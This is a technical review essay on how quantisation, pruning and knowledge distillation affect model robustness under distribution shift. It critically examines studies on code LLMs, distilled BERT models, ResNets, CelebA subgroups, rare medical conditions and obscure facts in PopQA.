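Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, reported that quantisation often makes language models more robust when they write code. They tested 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder families. They altered the programming instructions by capitalising random letters, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. For each model, alteration and benchmark, they measured how much the share of problems solved fell, then divided the original model's drop by the quantised model's drop. A ratio above 1 means that the quantised model was more robust to the alteration.

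Of 126 comparisons, the quantised model won 65 (51.59%), the original won 54 (42.86%) and 7 were ties. If each comparison without a tie were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that quantisation helps.

Even that calculation is generous, because the comparisons are not independent. Two of the four benchmarks reuse the problems of the other two with stricter tests, so one wrong program can count twice. The results also differed between benchmarks. Quantised models won 43 to 25 on the two versions of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, but lost 29 to 22 on the two versions of HumanEval. In their conclusion, Fang and colleagues give the winning share as 59.72%, which matches the MBPP comparisons alone.

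The ratio is unstable when the drops are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a ratio of 5 could mean that the original model failed five more problems after the alteration and the quantised model failed one more. The ratio also does not correct for ordinary accuracy, so a quantised model may show a smaller drop because it solved fewer problems before the alteration.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues added random noise to the models' weights and found that the quantised versions usually withstood more of it. This tests how models handle damaged weights rather than unfamiliar inputs. The noise may also have missed most of the quantised model, because they added it only to parameters that can receive gradients, and the quantisation software they used normally excludes its rounded weights from gradient updates.

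### Why rounding might improve robustness

Fang and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, discouraging a model from relying on fragile details of its training data. This is plausible when the rounding happens during training. According to the loss expansion, rounding with a grid spacing of $s$ raises the expected loss by about $s^2/24$ times the total curvature. Quantisation-aware training minimises the loss including this increase, so it should favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

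Suppose a network has a sharp minimum with a loss of 0.10 and a total curvature of 1,000, and a flat one with a loss of 0.12 and a total curvature of 100. Ordinary training favours the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. Rounding the weights to a grid with a spacing of 0.05 adds about 0.10 to the loss at the sharp minimum but only 0.01 at the flat one, so quantisation-aware training favours the flat minimum.

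Flatness could help under distribution shift if new data move the best weights a short distance away. At a distance of 0.3 from the new minimum, the loss is 0.45 higher than at the minimum in a direction with curvature 10, but only 0.045 higher in a direction with curvature 1. This assumes that the loss on new data has a similar shape to the training loss, which becomes less likely as the shift grows.

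The flat-minima argument does not apply to post-training quantisation. A trained model has already learned its fragile features and reached a minimum, and rounding its weights cannot move it to a different one. Fang and colleagues quantised trained models, so flat minima cannot explain the small advantage they found, even if it is real.

Bouguerra and colleagues offer an explanation that could apply to finished models. A network represents each image as values along many directions, and these values vary widely between images along some directions and only slightly along others. Rounding adds errors of roughly similar size in every direction. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, they barely affect a direction whose values have a standard deviation of 5, but they swamp one with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model then depends more on broad features and less on fine detail. This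 could make it less sensitive to noise but worse at recognising an animal against an unusual background.

Their measurements fit the first part of this account. Classification using only the eight strongest directions was more accurate in a quantised CLIP model than in the original, while classification using the directions beyond the 64th was less accurate. However, they made these measurements on ordinary ImageNet images, so the link between weak directions in the network and noise in the image remains an inference.

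*QT-DoG* (Javed, Le and Salzmann, 2025) tests the flat-minimum account most directly. It applies quantisation-aware training to domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several domains and must perform well on one left out of training. Bouguerra and colleagues cite it as evidence that rounding during training leads to flatter minima and better generalisation. They also note that earlier work on this effect covered only weight quantisation and examined only accuracy and domain generalisation.

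Their own experiments give the idea less support, since accuracy on natural shifts fell slightly even though half of their methods used simulated rounding during training. But fine-tuning on 1,000 images at a very low learning rate may not move a large model far enough to reach a different minimum.

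## Experiments on distilled students

A distilled student learns about its teacher only from the teacher's outputs on the transfer data, the inputs used for distillation. It may therefore miss abilities that those inputs don't require. A pruned or quantised network can keep these abilities because it starts from the original's weights. The bound of Li and He does not rule out such losses in students under distribution shift.

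### How closely students match their teachers

Students often disagree with their teachers even on familiar data. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured agreement, the share of test images on which student and teacher choose the same class. In an easy case, they trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits and distilled it into another with the same architecture, using 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough images, agreement exceeded 99%.

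The result was much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer data. The two networks were the same size, so the student had enough capacity to match its teacher exactly.

Stanton and colleagues then checked whether better transfer data would make students agree with their teacher more often. When the teacher was a group of five networks, students trained with ordinary cropping and flipping of the images agreed with it 84.5% of the time, and the best alternative raised this to 86%. Adding noise or unrelated images lowered both agreement and accuracy. Some of the agreement had little to do with distillation. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did,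 presumably because all the networks were right about the same easy images.

The main obstacle was optimisation. A ResNet-20 student matched a teacher with the same architecture on only 79% of the transfer images it was trained on after 300 passes over the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Starting the student's weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's raised agreement to nearly 100%, but starting them 25% of the way was not enough. A matching set of weights therefore existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not find it, so using more varied transfer data can give only limited help.

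In the ResNet-56 experiment, the students that agreed less with their teacher were more accurate, and some outperformed the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), by contrast, found that on small datasets closer agreement came with larger gains from distillation, although agreement again fell short of 100%. These tests all used data from the training distribution, so they don't measure how often students and teachers disagree under shift.

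### Distilled and pruned BERT models

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) ran an early test under distribution shift in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They compared BERT-base, a language model with 109 million parameters, with two distilled versions, DistilBERT and MiniLM, which have 66 million. They also included two models of the same size that had no teacher, one made from BERT's first six layers and the other a six-layer model pretrained from scratch.

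They fine-tuned every model on three tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in FEVER, whether evidence supports a claim; and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. The shifted test sets contain examples on which common shortcuts fail. They are HANS for MNLI, two "symmetric" sets for FEVER, and two PAWS sets for QQP. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

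| Model | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | HANS | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 | PAWS-wiki | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 48.9 | 34.7 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 84.5 | 89.9 | 51.2 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 48.1 | 34.6 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.0 |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 60.4 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
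| Six layers, from scratch | 81.6 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 33.9 |
| BERT, 40% sparsity | 84.0 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 54.7 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| BERT, 70% sparsity | 81.8 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 63.3 | 45.4 | 30.7 |

DistilBERT lost 1.9 points of accuracy on MNLI, the ordinary test, and 8.6 on HANS, which tests for distribution shift. Light pruning also lowered accuracy on HANS but barely changed it on MNLI. At 20% sparsity, MNLI accuracy rose by 0.2 points while HANS accuracy fell by 4.3. Removing about a fifth of BERT's attention heads left MNLI accuracy within 0.2 points of the original but lowered HANS accuracy by 4.3 to 6.1 points, depending on the run.

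HANS is the best evidence here because it has 30,000 examples. Each symmetric set has only 712 and PAWS-QQP has 677, so each accuracy figure on them is uncertain by about 3.6 points either way. Even BERT did worse than random guessing on PAWS-QQP. HANS is also limited, because BERT scored only 9.8 points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. DistilBERT lost nearly all of that advantage.

Du and colleagues blame shortcuts, which are patterns that usually give the right answer in the training data without understanding of the sentence. For example, "The manager thanked the driver" does not imply "The driver thanked the manager". A model that learned to answer "follows" whenever two sentences contain the same words will get this wrong, though the same rule works on many MNLI examples.

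To test this, they used an existing division of MNLI into easy examples, which a model can solve with shortcuts, and hard ones. The pruned model was 16.1 points less accurate on hard examples than on easy ones at 40% sparsity, and 22.7 points less accurate at 85%. The widening gap fits the shortcut account, but it would also follow from the margin argument, since hard examples probably lie closer to the decision boundary.

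Comparison with small models trained without teachers makes it difficult to attribute the students' loss of robustness to distillation. The six-layer model pretrained from scratch beat both distilled models on HANS and on both symmetric sets, but DistilBERT did best of the four small models on PAWS. Du and colleagues think distillation itself reduces robustness. They divide each model's relative drop in accuracy under shift by BERT's, and the averages are 1.159 and 1.162 for the distilled models and 1.130 and 1.155 for the two trained without teachers. These small differences are weak evidence for an effect of distillation, and the models' smaller size explains most of the loss at least as well.

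### Softening the teacher's answers

Their remedy makes the teacher less confident on examples that a shortcut could solve. First they prune BERT to five levels of sparsity and record how much the loss on each training example varies between them. Examples with a steady loss count as easy. Each example gets a difficulty $d$ between a lower limit, chosen for the task, and 1. The student then learns from softened teacher probabilities:

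$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,d}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,d}}$$

If the teacher's probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2% and $d = 0.5$, they become 69%, 21% and 10%. This is the same as giving each example its own temperature of $1/d$, which is 2 here. The hardest example has $d = 1$, so its probabilities don't change.

Ordinary distillation during fine-tuning raised MiniLM's accuracy on HANS from 51.4% to 53.7%, and the softened version raised it to 57.8%. Accuracy on MNLI also rose, from 83.1% to 83.7%. For BERT at 40% sparsity, the softened version raised HANS accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, close to the original's 59.8%. On PAWS-wiki, the softened version improved both compressed models by a point or less.

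The repaired pruned model scored 61.9% and 66.4% on the symmetric FEVER sets, better than BERT, so the method may improve fine-tuning in general as well as repair damage from compression. Applying it to the full-sized BERT would separate the two effects.

### Robust teachers and data augmentation

The BERT teacher was not very robust, which limited what its students could learn from it. *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs* (Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2021) started with more robust teachers, ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, including with AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment alters images by passing them through a randomly disturbed image-processing network. The students were ResNet-18s trained on 100 of ImageNet's classes. The tests used corrupted versions of the photographs, as well as drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

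Students became more robust even when the transfer data contained only clean images, so a student can evidently learn something about a teacher's behaviour on corrupted images from its outputs on clean ones. Distillation lowered a student's 50.7% error on corrupted images by up to about 12 percentage points. The best teacher was trained with both kinds of altered image. Its students were no more accurate on clean images than those of other teachers, so their gain on corrupted images was not simply a result of better overall accuracy.

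Distillation did not transfer every kind of robustness. A teacher trained partly on Instagram images was the most accurate on renditions, but its students did no better on them than other students. The students may have learned too little from clean photographs about how the teacher recognised drawings, although Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the cause was a difference in the features the teacher had learned.

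Training the student on altered images lowered its error more than distillation did. The table gives error rates. Every network except the first was trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment.

| Network | Weights | Clean | Corrupted | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 11.2 million | 11.9% | 50.7% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 13.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 with distillation | 11.2 million | 10.6% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
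| ResNet-50 (the teacher) | 22.4 million | 6.2% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.1 million | 7.3% | 20.8% | 45.0% |

Training on altered images, without a teacher, cut the ResNet-18's error on corrupted images by 22.7 points. Distillation then removed another 2 points, just over a quarter of the remaining gap to the teacher. It closed about the same share of the gap on renditions and a slightly larger share on clean images. So once the student trains on altered images, the teacher mostly improves its overall accuracy. Two other small networks had similar results, gaining about 3 points on renditions but only 0.4 and 1.1 points on corrupted images.

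Pruning worked better than distillation at the same number of weights. The pruned ResNet-50 lost almost nothing under corruption and 4.1 points on renditions, compared with 5.4 and 9.1 for the distilled student. However, the comparison may favour pruning because the teacher had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a network pruned from it would inherit features from all of them, while the student trained on only 100. In Du and colleagues' experiments, BERT pruned to 40% sparsity also beat the distilled models, which had about as many weights, on HANS and both symmetric sets.

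Altered images can also help choose which weights to prune. Hydra, a pruning method that gives each weight a score, can learn the scores from clean or altered images. At 90% sparsity, learning them from altered images lowered the ResNet-18's error by 1.5 points under corruption and 1 point on renditions, but raised it by 1 point on clean images. Combining Hydra with distillation gave the best results. With augmentation, even simple magnitude pruning removed 90% of the weights with little loss of robustness, which agrees with Liebenwein and colleagues' results from retraining on corrupted images.

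### Paraphrases as transfer data

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, applied a similar idea to text. They distilled models from two families, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5, on four tasks and tested each student on two shifted datasets per task. The Qwen student had 0.5 billion parameters and its teacher had 1.5 billion.

They report that the gap between student and teacher is much larger under shift than on familiar data, but their main results cover only students and so don't show its size. A DeBERTa student scored 70.6 on SQuAD-v2, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and 28.2 on Natural Questions, which uses real search queries. Without the teacher's scores, it is unclear how much of that 42-point drop comes from distillation.

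Their method, invariance-weighted distillation, has a language model write five paraphrases of each training example. The teacher answers all six versions, and $D_i$ measures how much its answers to example $i$ differ. The example's weight in the distillation loss is proportional to

$$w_i = e^{-D_i/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 1$, an example with $D_i = 0.1$ gets a weight of 0.90 and one with $D_i = 1$ gets 0.37, before rescaling to an average of 1. The weighting is meant to make the student imitate the teacher mainly where the teacher's answer doesn't depend on wording. But if the teacher relies on a shortcut that survives paraphrasing, its answer can be wrong and still stay the same, so the example keeps a high weight.

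Kannangara and Dutta also prove that the weighting reduces the share of the training signal that comes from changes in wording. The proof assumes that the teacher's sensitivity to wording is unrelated to how hard the example is for the student. That seems doubtful, since an ambiguous example is likely to make the teacher more sensitive to wording and also be harder for the student.

The weighted method scored best on 15 of the 16 shifted tests, but most of the largest gains came from the paraphrases. The score for HANS is accuracy, and the score for the reading tests is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

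| Student and test | Ordinary distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| DeBERTa, Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| DeBERTa, SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen, SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.8 |

The weighting added about 1.6 points on average. It helped more where paraphrases alone had lowered accuracy, which happened on half of the shifted tests. For example, paraphrases lowered the Qwen student's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 84.7% to 77.8%, and the weighting raised it back to 83.6%.

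On SQuAD-v2 itself, paraphrasing lowered the students' scores by 19 to 28 points, too much for most uses. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original distribution. Another possibility is that the students attempted more questions. That would lower scores on SQuAD-v2, where some questions have no answer, and raise them on tests where most questions have one.

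The amount of transfer data mattered more than the weighting. Increasing the transfer set from 5,000 to 50,000 examples raised the DeBERTa student's accuracy from 52.0% to 68.2% on HANS, but only from 83.3% to 87.4% on MNLI. Testing only on MNLI would therefore understate the benefit of the larger set.

### Distillation during pretraining

Distillation looks much better in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), which used it while pretraining language models on educational web text. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Its 24 teachers ranged from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. For comparison, Lu and Liu trained the same student without a teacher, on the same data in the same order.

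They measured perplexity on held-out web text and on 11 other collections, including code, mathematics, legal documents and news. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows how much each teacher improved the student compared with training without a teacher.

| Teacher | Familiar text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | −0.3% | +1.6% |
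| 1.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | +1.0% | +3.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | +4.2% | +8.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% |

The largest gain on other text was 8.9%, compared with 4.3% on familiar text. Even a teacher less than half the student's size improved predictions on other text, though it slightly worsened them on familiar text. The strongest teacher did not help the student most, and Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher has to suit its student. They chose the balance between the teacher's outputs and the real text separately for each kind of test, which may exaggerate the smallest gains.

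Any better model would show part of the larger gain on other text. When Lu and Liu trained 1.7-billion-parameter models without a teacher, increasing the training data from 50 to 100 billion tokens lowered perplexity by about 7% on familiar text and 11% on other text. At that ratio, the best student's 4.2% improvement on familiar text should come with an improvement of about 6% on other text. It improved by 8.9% there, so roughly 3 percentage points look like extra robustness. This estimate is rough because it rests on two models and the paper averages the two sets of figures differently.

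### Comparing students with teachers and with untaught models

These studies conflict largely because they compare the student with different models. Lu and Liu report gains over a model of the same size trained without a teacher, while Du and colleagues mainly report losses relative to the original model. A study that gives enough figures allows both comparisons on the same shifted data.

| Student and shifted test | Against the teacher | Against the same size without that teacher |
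|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, HANS (Du and colleagues) | 8.6 points worse | 1.0 point worse |
| MiniLM, distilled again in fine-tuning, HANS (Du and colleagues) | 6.1 points worse | 2.3 points better |
| ResNet-18, corrupted images (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 5.4 points worse | 2.0 points better |
| ResNet-18, renditions (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 9.1 points worse | 3.6 points better |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model, other text (Lu and Liu) | Perplexity about a third higher | Perplexity 8.9% lower |

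Every student in the table did worse than its teacher. Most did better than a similar model trained without that teacher, but DistilBERT and the distilled ResNet-18 on Office-31 did not. Kannangara and Dutta's main results don't allow either comparison. A student can also beat a weak teacher, as Lu and Liu's did when the teacher had only 0.7 billion parameters.

It is less clear that students fall further behind their teachers under shift than on familiar data. DistilBERT did on HANS, and the ResNet-18, which was 4.4 points behind on clean images, fell further behind on shifted ones. But in Lu and Liu's best case, the student's perplexity was about 44% higher than the teacher's on familiar text and only about 35% higher on other text.

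## Which individual inputs a compressed model gets wrong

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after compression. If 70 correct answers become wrong and 66 wrong ones become correct, accuracy falls by 0.4 points, although 13.6% of the results have changed. Comparing answers one by one reveals these changes and can test whether most of the new errors occur on rare inputs, as the memorisation account predicts.

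In some studies, compression reduces accuracy more on rare inputs than on common ones. Pruned classifiers of medical images tend to lose more accuracy on rare diseases, and small quantised language models lose the meanings of rare words sooner than those of common ones. But many of the ImageNet photographs on which pruned and dense models disagree are ambiguous rather than rare, and compressed models often lose a larger share of their accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones.

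### Affected classes and images

Hooker and colleagues first asked whether compression harms some ImageNet classes more than others. If it harmed them all in proportion, the ratio of each class's accuracy to overall accuracy would stay the same:

$$\frac{\beta_0^c}{\beta_0^M} = \frac{\beta_t^c}{\beta_t^M}$$

Here $\beta^c$ is accuracy on class $c$, $\beta^M$ is overall accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and $t$ mark the dense models and the models with sparsity $t$. To test this, they subtracted each model's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class, which gave 30 differences for the dense models and 30 for the compressed ones. They then compared the two sets using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different means, and counted the class as affected if the p-value was 0.05 or less.

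An image is a "pruning identified exemplar" if the most common prediction for it among the 30 pruned models differs from that among the 30 dense models. The definition doesn't use the true label, so it also includes images that the pruned models get right and the dense ones get wrong.

| ImageNet models | Overall accuracy | Affected classes, of 1,000 | Exemplars, of 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
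| Dense | 76.68% | | |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make about 50 classes count as affected. The 58 classes for the 16-bit models and the 68 at 30% sparsity are little more than that, but the 170 at 50% sparsity and 637 at 90% are far above it. Among the affected classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so a few classes had disproportionate losses while overall accuracy stayed stable. On CIFAR-10, pruning affected at most two of the ten classes.

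Some of the 637 classes may have lost accuracy only in proportion to the overall decline. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell to 94.7% of its original value. With the same proportional drop, a class that started at 95% would lose 5.1 points, while one that started at 40% would lose 2.1. Both losses fit the equation, but the t-test compares differences rather than ratios, so with enough models it would flag both classes.

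In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, quantisation affected more classes than pruning at the same overall accuracy, but fewer at similar storage. Fixed-point 8-bit models and models with 30% sparsity both had 76.46% accuracy, with 119 classes affected by quantisation and 68 by pruning. The 8-bit weights save 75% of the space, and even 70% sparsity affected 372 classes. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, but they base this on a comparison of mild compression with severe, the 8-bit models against 90% sparse models, which had 637 affected classes.

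### Disagreement that comes from retraining

Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly changes a network, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points. Yet the 16-bit models produced 2,019 exemplars, nearly as many as pruning half the weights did. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each compression method, so the dense and 16-bit models started from different random weights. They don't report a comparison between two sets of dense models, but the 16-bit result approximates one.

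A calculation shows how such disagreement arises. Suppose a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, and each newly trained dense model has a 60% chance of labeling it "canoe" and a 40% chance of labeling it "paddle". Two sets of 30 such models will have different majority labels nearly a quarter of the time. If the chance of "canoe" is 70%, they will differ about 2% of the time, and at 90% they will almost never differ.

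Pruning to 50% sparsity gives only 174 more exemplars than the baseline of 2,019, and pruning to 30% gives 200 fewer. The evidence that moderate pruning changes the answers to particular images is therefore weak. At 90% sparsity, the count is two and a half times the baseline, which retraining can't explain.

The same problem affects the accuracy figures. Dense models correctly classify 39.81% of the exemplars found at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Their accuracy is only 28.74% on the exemplars found at 50% sparsity. If nearly all the dense models agree on the right answer for an image, pruning is unlikely to change the majority answer, so exemplars will be difficult images almost by definition. The lower figure at 50% sparsity fits this, because most of those exemplars are probably images on which the dense models already disagreed.

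Compressing one fixed model avoids the problem, because nothing is retrained. Dutta and colleagues did this for language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which introduced "flips" as a measure of changed answers. Of the six quantisation schemes they tested on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, one changed hardly any answers, but the others produced flips on up to 13.6% of questions, even where accuracy was similar. Removing layers and pruning with Wanda also increased flips on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while accuracy held steady.

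Even a fixed model can change its answers, so compression doesn't necessarily cause every flip. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision-making model can become, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the inference software or changing the software or batch size. A small flip rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

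If the margin argument is right, flips should be most common where the original model was nearly undecided. *Sirius-Tiamat* also cites a result by Almeida Felicio that, in 19 language models, the flip rate was close to the average total variation between the original and compressed models' answer probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so a shift from 60% and 40% to 50% and 50% has a total variation of 10%. Engineers can measure total variation without knowing the correct answers, so it would be useful for monitoring a model on new kinds of input.

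### Rare images or ambiguous ones

To find out what the exemplars had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images. The sample was balanced between exemplars and other images, and the volunteers did not know which were which.

| Description | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Shows several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
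| Label wrong or impossible to confirm | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a painting | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Corrupted, overlaid with text or black and white | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression impairs accuracy on less frequent kinds of image, but most of these descriptions of the images concern ambiguity, and none measures how often similar images occur in the training set. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, a pruned model can switch from one label to the other without losing any knowledge. Telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab is a better test of lost knowledge, and the need for such fine distinctions was also the clearest difference between the two groups of images.

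Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the task is often badly specified and suggest that better data might help more than extra weights. The baseline of 2,019 also matters, because images on which retrained models disagree would show many of the same traits. A comparison with the exemplars from the 16-bit models could separate the damage done by pruning from ambiguity that was already present.

The volunteers found that corrupted images were no more common among the exemplars than elsewhere. This is consistent with the large losses under added noise, because the flaws in ordinary ImageNet photographs are mostly much milder than the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

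### Under-represented groups in CelebA

Demographic labels give a more direct way to look for losses on rare inputs. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues used them with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared sets of 30 dense and compressed models, testing six levels of pruning from 30% to 99% sparsity and two kinds of 8-bit quantisation. Wu, Semenova and colleagues cite this study in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) as evidence that pruning and quantisation both amplify errors on under-represented groups at every level of compression. Tran and colleagues later found a similar pattern for ethnic groups in UTKFace.

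Overall accuracy changed little even when pruning produced many exemplars. In the first study by Hooker and colleagues, the accuracy of CelebA models that classified hair as blond or dark fell from 94.73% before pruning to 94.07% at 90% sparsity, while the number of exemplars rose to 3,229. Using 8-bit weights produced only about 400.

The share of CelebA images that changed is less certain. Hooker and colleagues give 3,229 images as 16.17% of the test set and report accuracy of about 50% on them. Errors on these images alone would then produce an error rate of about 8%, but the pruned models' total error was only about 6%. The count may come from a larger set of images, in which case the true share would be much smaller. This uncertainty does not affect the finding that more images change as sparsity rises.

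Training length also affects the size of subgroup differences. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which pruned ResNet-18s on CelebA, used relatively long training because it gave higher accuracy and less bias. Longer training may therefore prevent some of the harm seen in briefly trained models without pruning fewer weights.

### Rare diseases

Class frequency is easiest to study in medical images, where some classes have far more examples than others. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used a chest X-ray dataset in which the most common label, "no finding", has 44,625 training images and the rarest condition has 88. Their second dataset covers eight kinds of skin lesion, with 203 to 10,944 training images each.

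They pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to sparsities of up to 95%, in steps of 5 points, and repeated each experiment three times. Two methods removed weights from trained networks without retraining, either the smallest weights or a random selection. The other two, SNIP and GraSP, chose the weights before the networks trained on the medical images. SNIP removes the weights with the lowest value of

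$$\left|\theta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight and $L$ is the training loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. GraSP tries to keep the weights that help training make progress after pruning.

With all four methods, rarer classes generally lost 20% of their average precision at lower sparsity than common classes did, and by 95% sparsity they had lost more. Average precision is high when a model ranks the images that show a disease above those that don't. SNIP preserved accuracy best overall, but its networks were trained after pruning, so we can't conclude that it chooses weights better than magnitude pruning does.

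The result for random pruning is informative because random pruning can't single out the weights that rare classes need. Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks learn common diseases through many overlapping features and rare ones through only a few, so losing the same share of weights would harm rare classes more. They did not measure this redundancy directly.

Part of the trend may come from measuring performance by average precision. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the label, which is 38% for "no finding" and 0.3% for the rarest condition in the chest X-ray test set. Suppose a dense network scores 70% on "no finding" and 10% on the rare condition. A 20% relative loss takes the common label 44% of the way down to chance, but the rare one only 21% of the way. The rare condition would reach a 20% loss sooner even if pruning moved both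 labels the same fraction of the way to chance.

This mainly affects the few most common labels, because chance performance is close to zero for the others. It probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Rare classes also have few test images (as few as 55 for one chest condition), so their scores are noisy. There is fairly strong evidence that pruning hurts performance more on rare diseases than on common ones, but the relative losses may overstate the difference.

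Khalid and colleagues also measured which parts of an image most influenced the prediction, and how much these regions changed after pruning. The changes depended mainly on the pruning method and did not consistently rise or fall as classes became rarer.

### Famous and obscure facts

Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for factual knowledge. They applied eleven quantisation and pruning methods to three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B). Their main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, which they ranked by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page receives and split into three equal groups called head, middle and tail.

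The relative retention shift compares the retention rate $r_g$, the share of its accuracy that group $g$ keeps, with the rate $r$ for all questions:

$$RS_g = (r_g - r) \times 100$$

Suppose half the questions are head questions and half are tail questions, and accuracy falls from 60% to 30% on the head and from 10% to 7% on the tail.

| Questions | Before | After | Points lost | Retention | Retention shift |
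|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 60% | 30% | 30 | 50% | −3 |
| Tail | 10% | 7% | 3 | 70% | +17 |
| All | 35% | 18.5% | 16.5 | 53% | |

The head keeps a smaller share of its accuracy than the tail does, but it is still far more accurate. Most of the correct answers come from the head, so overall retention is close to the head's and differs more from the tail's.

On PopQA, the tail had a higher retention shift than the head in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. With the standard 4-bit methods GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, every shift was within 5.3 points of zero. At 50% unstructured sparsity, the tail's retention was 16.5 to 28.4 points above overall retention, and the head's was 1.3 to 13.8 points below it. The differences were even larger with the 2:4 and 4:8 sparsity patterns.

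The 105 combinations use the same three models and the same questions, so they are far from 105 independent tests. On a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, which covers films, books, academic papers and general knowledge, the tail did better in only 82 of 105 combinations, and the differences were smaller.

Lucky guesses could explain much of this. A model that knows nothing about an obscure politician may still answer "politician" when asked for the person's occupation, and PopQA marks a response as correct if it contains any accepted answer. If a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest correctly with probability $q$, its accuracy is

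$$a = k + (1-k)q$$

Suppose $q$ is 4.4% for both groups, and compression erases 54% of the known facts in each without changing the guessing rate. Accuracy then falls from 60% to 30% on the head and from 10% to 7% on the tail, as in the table. The tail seems to retain more only because guesses make up a larger share of its correct answers.

Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have asked the same questions about invented people and places, counted how often the models happened to give the accepted answer, and subtracted that rate from both groups.

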